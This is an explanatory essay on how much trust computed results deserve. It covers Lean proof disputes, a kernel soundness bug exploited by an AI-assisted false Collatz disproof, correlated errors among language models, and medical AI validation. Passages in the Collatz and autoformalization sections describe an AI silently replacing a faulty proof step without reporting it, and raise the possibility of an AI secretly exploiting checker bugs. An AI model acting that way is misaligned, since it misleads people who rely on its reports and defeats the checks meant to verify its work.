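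The same day, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues published *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, which gives a short version that they had checked themselves and traces its crucial ideas to earlier work. One of them, Timothy Gowers, indicated that he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

On August 1 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, this time with a Lean proof of every result. One result is a counterexample to Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture. In mathematics, a group is a set of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, but it generally loses some information about the group. Connes conjectured that no information is lost if the group has property (T), a kind of rigidity, and meets the infinite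 conjugacy class (ICC) condition. A group meets the ICC condition if it is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are versions of the same operation seen from different positions.

Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups do not meet the ICC condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other readers found an apparent mistake in its group theory. Some people asked chatbots which side was right. At the end of August, Kallel and El Louadi described the dispute as unresolved, and in mid-September theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing the critique's abstract on Mastodon. The abstract mentions two separate objections, both formalized in Lean without errors.

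If the two sides' Lean proofs were about the same groups and used the same definitions, together they would prove a contradiction. So either the kernel was faulty or at least one formal statement did not mean what its author said. According to Kallel and El Louadi, OpenAI's formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way, but the dispute is about whether OpenAI's lemmas on the condition apply to the groups it constructed. A kernel checks this, since it rejects a lemma applied to an object that doesn't meet the lemma's conditions. A reader who accepts the definition and trusts the kernel therefore has no reason to doubt that the groups are ICC.

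Someone still had to read the other definitions. The Connes statement is 223 lines long and has 22 definitions of its own. Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 such definitions across the release, and OpenAI's records list its review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the definition of property (T) considers only spaces up to a certain size, and they leave it to experts to say whether this matters. It doesn't for countable groups like these, because a countable group that fails the usual definition already fails it on a space small enough to be included.

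Other counterexamples have since settled the conjecture itself. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity*, gives one with an ordinary written proof. Zhou found it with the help of an OpenAI model and had a draft by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. He thanks specialists including Cyril Houdayer and Yehuda Shalom for their comments. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, on Anthropic's website, gives another counterexample. Weisstein's entry on the reference site MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, now lists the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI.

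Zhou also explains why OpenAI's groups work. Both constructions start with a commutative group *D* and a second group *H* that acts on it. The algebra records how *H* moves the points of a space derived from *D*, but not how to add those points, so two different choices of *D* can give the same algebra. For example, the four positions of a four-hour clock form a group, and so do the four settings of two light switches. Both groups have the same algebra, which is four separate copies of the complex numbers. But moving the clock forward an hour takes four repetitions to get back to the start, while flipping any combination of switches takes only two. OpenAI's basic pair of groups differs in the same way, since only one has an element that takes four repetitions.

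Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different outcomes to a lack of qualified readers in August. They recommend that a named expert take responsibility for reading each formal statement, which would be useful. But their two cases also differ in other ways. Anyone who remembers school geometry can understand the unit-distance problem, while few people know both von Neumann algebras and Lean. Mathematicians could eventually stop arguing about whether the conjecture was true because they had a proof they could read, so nobody had to audit the 223 lines to settle that. Those lines still matter for a further result, because only OpenAI's counterexample, of the three, gives infinitely many different groups with the same algebra, which answers a question Sorin Popa asked in 2013.

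### Does the code compile, and what does it prove?

Buzzard's second question can take a lot of computing power to answer, though it sounds trivial. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, because Lean is a programming language and an untrusted file could delete the user's files.

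Code that used to compile may also stop compiling. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files failed under the latest release of Lean, although nobody had changed them. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified which release to use. The site repaired both files without altering any theorem.

Code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will give only a warning. An author can also add a convenient claim as an axiom. Rute (2025) told Lean users that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Rute also warned about contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem. If a file assumes that 1 = 2, the kernel will accept a proof of any statement under that assumption.

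The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with a program called Comparator. The user supplies a file stating the theorem they want proved, and the untrusted author supplies a file with the proof. Comparator runs the author's file in a sandbox and checks that it proves the user's statement using only axioms that the user allows.

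Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the conditions for the guarantee. Among other things, the sandbox must work and the kernel must be correct. If the user also turns on the nanoda kernel, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. Comparator can't check whether the user's own file states what the user meant.

Even a list of axioms needs careful reading. Between two releases of Lean, the axiom of choice was added to the lists for eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems, because the new release proved a minor fact differently. The theorems meant the same as before, but the site had promised readers that the theorems did not need that axiom. Lean's command for running several kernels at once also prints a list of axioms, but that list covers the whole project, including Lean's basic library, so the user has to check a theorem individually to see which axioms it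 depends on.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. Both Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted the proof.

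According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same method could have proved the conjecture just as easily. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

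The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are definitions such as "a tree is a list of smaller trees". For such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary one. A parameter that nothing else in the original definition used disappeared from the auxiliary version, so the kernel never checked it. An author could therefore put something invalid there and use it to derive a contradiction. The part of Lean that people normally type into would have caught this, but a program can bypass it by sending definitions directly to the kernel.

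Nanoda did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped. But the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It didn't check a type name in expressions that pick out one part of a structure. The false proof put such an expression in the place that the kernel skipped, and nanoda wrongly accepted it. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

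An honest mistake would be very unlikely to get past both kernels. But if any false proof can pass both, someone who deliberately searches for one may find it with a thorough enough search, however rare such proofs are. Freivalds's test for matrix products avoids this problem by using random numbers that a cheat can't predict, but a kernel runs the same public code every time.

Kernels can also share bugs. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its author had adapted that part of the official code. So adding more kernels helps most when different people write them in different ways and users keep them all up to date. Breitner had not yet seen an AI try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked, so the danger of an AI secretly doing this remained theoretical.

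### Paulson's criticism

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's design makes such bugs more likely. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he objects that Lean's kernel includes rules for complicated features like nested inductive types. The HOL family of proof assistants constructs everything from a few simple axioms, in code outside the kernel. This is tedious to program, but a mistake in that code can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, or best of all Candle, a version of HOL Light that has itself been proved correct.

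Paulson also objects to storing a complete proof so that a second program can check it. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and then, when the first car breaks down, finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted.

Paulson seems right about the size of the kernel, since the Collatz bug was in the sort of code he would have kept out of it. His case against a second checker is weaker. Two days after his post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used a specialized AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Stored proofs also let strangers check the Riemann hypothesis proof with several kernels in November. But they are a burden, as Paulson says, and in October de Moura conceded that the current way of passing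 proofs to other kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects.

### Verified kernels

A more thorough remedy is a kernel proved never to accept a false theorem. Breitner first tried to build a kernel that would produce a certificate for every proof it checked by justifying each of its steps in a simpler logical system, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. He then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a kernel with a single proof that covers every possible input.

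Con-leche's correctness proof shows that everything the kernel accepts has a meaning in set theory under which it is true. No such meaning could make "False" true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. This rules out the sort of programming mistake that the Collatz proof exploited, even when someone is deliberately looking for one. The correctness proof doesn't slow down checking, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

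The guarantee still assumes that the set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means that any proof of this kind has to assume something similar. It also assumes that con-leche's correctness proof is valid. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which looks circular, but a bug in the kernel would matter only if the proof happened to depend on it, and people can also check the proof with other kernels.

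The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. Con-ron uses a different compiler, which is very unlikely to have the same bug. Since October, Lean has come with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs all four.

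Verified kernels answer Buzzard's fourth question about as well as anyone could hope, but they don't help with his first. Con-leche would correctly accept a disproof of Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, because that statement is false.

### Is the written proof right?

A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true without showing that the proof in the accompanying paper is right. This matters more now that AI systems usually translate the paper into Lean, which mathematicians call autoformalization. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example using the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument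 in Lean, ChatGPT returned a proof that Lean accepted, but it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead of the ones they had submitted.

An AI system that succeeds whenever Lean accepts its proof has an incentive to repair or replace a faulty step, but none to report it. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof of this result departs from the paper.

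One difference between the paper and the Lean version is in a lemma that limits how fast the solution of an auxiliary equation can vary. The paper bounds *m* derivatives of the solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from, but the Lean version needs *m* + 5. Both arguments split the function into waves and add up their effects. With *m* + 4 derivatives, the effect of a wave of frequency *k* shrinks like 1/*k*³. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency near *k* is proportional to *k*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*k*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/*k*⁴, which requires one more derivative. The paper's stronger estimate therefore looks right, but the Lean files don't prove it.

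The other difference is in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operation, but it gets a different bound, which depends on an additional quantity and does not imply the paper's estimate.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. They don't say that the paper's written proof is wrong, but argue that it needs the same peer review as any other. They also prove that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, a task they show to be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst case, and most papers may be much easier to translate.

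OpenAI described its files as formalizations of the "results presented in" the paper, and a different proof of the same theorem arguably fits that description. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas elsewhere. Anyone who needs the version with *m* + 4 derivatives has to check the paper's argument, because the Lean files support only the weaker version. Finding such mismatches by hand is slow, but when Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about each of these two passages, it identified the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. Authors could make similar comparisons and tell readers which lemmas their Lean code covers.

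## Results backed only by a track record

Many computed results come with neither a certificate nor a proof. A simulation may predict how a bridge will behave in a storm, or a program may report that a scan shows no tumor, and no quick calculation can confirm the answer. People can instead check how the method's earlier results turned out. This track record is evidence about the method rather than the particular answer, so anyone relying on it has to judge whether the new case is enough like the old ones.

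### What a clean record proves

Suppose a program has read 300 scans correctly in a row. If it misreads a fraction *p* of scans, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 74% if the program misreads one scan in 1,000, so the record is weak evidence against an error rate that low. The chance falls to about 5% if the program misreads one in 100.

When *n* cases have produced no errors, statisticians often rule out any error rate that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate, *p*, is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so this 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of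 keyhole operations without any deaths or complications. For a surgeon with 60 such operations, the upper bound on the complication rate is about 5%.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If a tester runs 3,000 cases to show an error rate below one in 1,000 and finds one error, the tester will need about 4,700 cases in total, with no further errors. The cases must also be independent, so 300 readings of the same scan count as one case.

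The bound is not an estimate of the error rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate can lead to poor decisions. Suppose a new operation has caused no deaths in 100 patients, and the established one kills 2%. Using the 3% bound as the new operation's death rate would favor the old one. But if every death rate was considered equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 100 successes is about 1%, which favors the new one. Another common way of assuming nothing beforehand gives about 0.5%. It is better to start from what surgeons know about similar operations.

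For very low failure rates, no practical amount of testing is enough. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered flight software that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about ten billion hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

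Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, five repairs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.08%. Butler and Finelli estimated that programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to make it reliable enough for an aircraft, and that finding the last one would take 42 years even if they tested the program at 1,000 times its normal speed.

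### Programs that fail together

Engineers have tried to get around this limit by running several programs and taking a majority vote. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two of them fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the vote would go wrong about once in 93 million hours. But if the programs share faults, it could go wrong as often as once in 93 hours. Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't determine whether the failures are independent, because measuring such rare joint failures takes as long as testing the whole system.

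In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

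Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But 1,255 tests caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those tests caused eight to fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, only about 127 tests would have caused more than one program to fail.

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail in a program with limited precision. The cosines of 0.1° and 0.2°, for example, differ by less than 0.00001, so the program may treat the two angles as equal.

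Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on no others, so it fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or 100 times as many.

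Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless, only that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated their experiment with AI coding agents in place of students:

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program in a million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
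| Tests on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 127 | About 115 |

The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, but many made the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13.

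Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 ways of choosing three of the programs, and the groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. More than half of the single programs' failures came from the worst program, which two better ones can outvote. About two thirds of the groups never failed. The others failed about 416 times each on average, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

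*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. When the same model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have given.

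### Asking several language models

People often ask several language models the same question and take agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Agreement is weaker evidence the more often the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

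Later studies found similar overlaps in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick its answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

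Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation *r*, the judges are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. More models with the same correlation could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

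When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. But Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may come from sentences that people also find ambiguous.

The average correlation between pairs of models' errors doesn't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. Suppose models A and B each get a random half of the questions wrong, independently of each other, and model C is wrong if and only if exactly one of them is. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated, but all three are never wrong together. Three fully independent models with the same error rates would all be wrong on one question in eight.

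No method of choosing among models' answers can help when all of them are wrong, so the rate of joint failure matters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 math problems, or about 5%. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right, though by the 3/*n* rule the true rate of joint failure could still be about 2%. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions without the options, every model failed on ten of them. Multiple choice probably hides some joint failures, because with enough models one is likely to guess correctly.

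Choosing a second model from a different company may help less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to separate the two effects. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

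If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them when they used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

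Correlated errors also make the second model a weaker check. Suppose both models accept every true claim and 10% of false ones. If their errors were independent, the second model's acceptance would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 10. With an error correlation of 0.36, it would multiply them by only about 2.4.

People can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But this test misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

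### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism extends Goldman's theory to simulations that nobody can follow step by step. Unlike Goldman, they expect researchers to be able to give reasons for thinking the methods they rely on are reliable, and they describe four sources of such reasons.

The strongest source is what engineers call verification and validation. In this narrower sense, verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real system. A second source is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and check whether they all give the same result. A third is the past successes and failures of the techniques a simulation uses. The last source Durán and Formanek give is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own for most simulations.

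Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people and modeled their contacts in detail. The other divided the population into regions and treated the people in each region more or less alike. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the simpler model predicted that an additional 5% to 10% of the population would fall ill. Durán and Formanek think the agreement justifies researchers in believing the predicted timing.

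Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that agreement between models is good evidence only against errors they are unlikely to share. The two simulations started from the same conditions, so a wrong assumption about the start of the epidemic could have moved both peaks by a similar amount. Comparing the simulated peaks with that of a real epidemic would be a stronger test.

Another difficulty is that the methods researchers use to show that a simulation is reliable must themselves be reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this and say they can't answer where this chain of requirements ends. Researchers can often end it by comparing predictions with what later happened, but they can't do this yet for predictions about the climate a century from now. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that expert knowledge matters more than validation in climate science because data are scarce. Their account therefore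 depends most on expert knowledge, its weakest source, where the track record is shortest.

The account also lacks a measure of how much reliability each source adds. A person who needs to be 99% sure before acting can't tell whether a result called "reliable" meets that standard. Goldman's problem of how broadly to describe a process also remains, since a weather model can have an excellent record of predicting rain a day ahead and a poor one a month ahead.

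### London and Rudin on opaque models in medicine

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the bioethicist Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Because theories about the causes of disease are often incomplete or wrong, London thinks a careful trial is better evidence for a treatment than a plausible mechanism. He would judge AI systems the same way, by testing their accuracy, and have regulators limit each system to the tasks on which it has passed such tests.

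In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, published the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one will do. A person can follow how an interpretable model gets from data to prediction. Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model afterward, partly because the explanation may not match what the model does.

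Rudin denies that people usually have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. For example, a list of three rules based only on age, sex and previous offenses predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program whose questionnaire has more than 100 items. A defendant can find a wrong entry far more easily when the model is three rules than when it is a secret formula. Rudin also argues more generally that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

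Much of the dispute is therefore about how often an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one. When the two are equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque model. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure, and weaker for images, where a pixel means nothing by itself. If the interpretable model makes one extra mistake per 1,000 patients, it will make 1,000 more mistakes across a million patients.

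London's comparison with drugs also has a limit. An aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, but a model's output depends on how each hospital records its data and treats its patients. A model that has passed a test in one hospital may therefore fail in another.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard statistical method scored 0.77. But another program, which produced readable rules, had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

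The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average patient. If a hospital had sent them home because the program rated them low-risk, they would have lost the treatment that made their risk low.

Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, but 20% would die if sent home. A program that predicts 5% will be right as long as hospitals keep sending these patients to intensive care. Researchers could test it on thousands more records and find no fault with it, but if doctors sent these patients home because their predicted risk was low, the death rate would rise to 20%.

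The researchers decided that the neural network was too risky to use. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues later trained an interpretable model that adds up separate scores for each factor and for a few pairs of factors. It was about as accurate as the best of the other methods they tried. Its scores showed the same misleading effect for asthma, and also for chronic lung disease and a history of heart disease. Doctors could see and change these scores.

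This case supports Rudin because people found the problem by reading a model, but they also needed to know how hospitals treat asthma. A reader without that knowledge might have accepted the rule, and an overconfident reader might delete a surprising rule that is true. Testing predictions against old records would not have been enough to catch the error, but London's approach could have caught it if the trial had compared patients whose doctors followed the program's advice with patients who received the usual care.

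### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported programs that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee tested such programs in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The programs did very well on new images from the same collections as their training data, but much worse on images from other hospitals.

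The training images of patients with COVID-19 often came from different hospitals than the images of patients without it. A program could therefore get most answers right by recognizing where an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues found that the programs relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as the letters technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. When they swapped these markers between images, the programs' predictions changed.

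Testing at another hospital is a good way to expose such shortcuts, but it doesn't catch all of them. If both hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, for example, a program that recognizes portable scans may do well at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that good results on outside data don't prove that a program is detecting the disease. The program's record at those two hospitals would still be accurate, but it could stop being a reliable guide to future results as soon as one of them bought new scanners.

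### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden provides a much better test of an opaque program. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and that one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

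Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. Some are cancers the screening missed, and others grow quickly between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

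The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they don't establish the 12% reduction that several news reports attributed to AI. The researchers had set out to show that the new method was no more than 20% worse, and they succeeded.

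Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers in its group, against 73.8% for standard screening. Epocrates reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The AI also reduced the number of readings by about 44%. The higher detection rate is encouraging but harder to interpret, because doctors found about 65 more cancers in the AI group, including interval cancers, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Screening with AI probably found some of these cancers earlier, but others might never have caused harm. AusDoc reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types in the AI group, which suggests that some of the earlier detection was useful.

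The MASAI trial supports London's view that a trial can justify using a program without an explanation of its results. Because the researchers randomized how the women were screened, they could see the consequences of relying on the AI's scores, which the old pneumonia records could not show. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't justify using the AI alone.

### When a record carries over

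The MASAI results apply most directly to women like those in the trial, screened with the same program, in the same way and on similar equipment. If any of these changes, the record may still be a useful guide, but anyone relying on it needs a reason to think the change doesn't matter. An accurate explanation can supply one. For example, if a program detects tumors by their shape, a new style of label on the image should make no difference.

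A track record can also be used to predict errors on a different mix of cases if it includes separate error rates for each kind. Suppose a program misreads 1% of images from fixed scanners and 20% of those from portable ones. In a hospital where 2% of images come from portable scanners, its overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. In a hospital where 60% of images come from portable scanners, it is 12.4%. Someone who knows both rates can work out the second figure before using the program there, which the 1.4% alone would not allow.

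The 3/*n* rule applies to each kind of case separately. If a program has made no mistakes on 3,000 patients, the upper bound on its overall error rate is 0.1%. But if only 30 of those patients were under 40, the bound for that age group is 10%.

Updating a program raises a similar problem, because its track record is for the old version. This matters in breast screening, where it takes years to find out which cancers a program missed. MASAI's final results came out three years after the last woman joined the trial. Researchers can partly make up for this by running the new version on stored mammograms from women whose later health they know. This would not have worked for the pneumonia program, because old hospital records can't show what would have happened to patients with asthma if their doctors had sent them home.

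## Explanations that nobody has checked

People often take a convincing explanation as evidence that a result is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often they would have been convinced if the result were wrong. Suppose a program explains its answers, and its users find the explanation convincing for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 95/90, or about 1.06, which makes it very weak evidence. If users found the explanation convincing for only 10% of the wrong answers, it would multiply the odds by 9.5.

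Nobody knows these percentages for mathematical proofs. Mathematicians are hard to convince, but they have sometimes believed a wrong proof for years.

### Kempe's color swaps

Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in *On the Geographical Problem of the Four Colours* (1879), and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. The proof also seemed to explain the theorem, because it gave a method for coloring any map one country at a time and recoloring earlier countries when the four colors ran out.

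Suppose only one country still lacks a color, and its four neighbors are, in order around it, red, blue, green and yellow. The countries you can reach from the red neighbor by passing only through red and green ones form a chain. If this chain doesn't include the green neighbor, you can swap red and green along it. The red neighbor turns green, no two touching countries end up with the same color, and red is free for the uncolored country. If the chain does include the green neighbor, it separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. The blue-yellow chain that starts at the blue neighbor then can't reach the yellow neighbor, so swapping colors along that chain frees blue.

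This argument is correct. With five neighbors, though, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, and he showed only that each was safe by itself. In *Map-Colour Theorem* (1890), Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake using a map of 25 countries, but nine are enough to show it. In the map below, countries A to E surround M in that order, and M has no color yet.

| Country | Neighbors | Color so far | A coloring that works |
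|---|---|---|---|
| M | A, B, C, D, E | None | Blue |
| A | M, B, E, P | Red | Yellow |
| B | M, A, C, P, Q | Blue | Red |
| C | M, B, D, Q | Red | Yellow |
| D | M, C, E, Q, S | Green | Red |
| E | M, A, D, P, S | Yellow | Green |
| P | A, B, E, Q, S | Green | Blue |
| Q | B, C, D, P, S | Yellow | Green |
| S | D, E, P, Q | Blue | Yellow |

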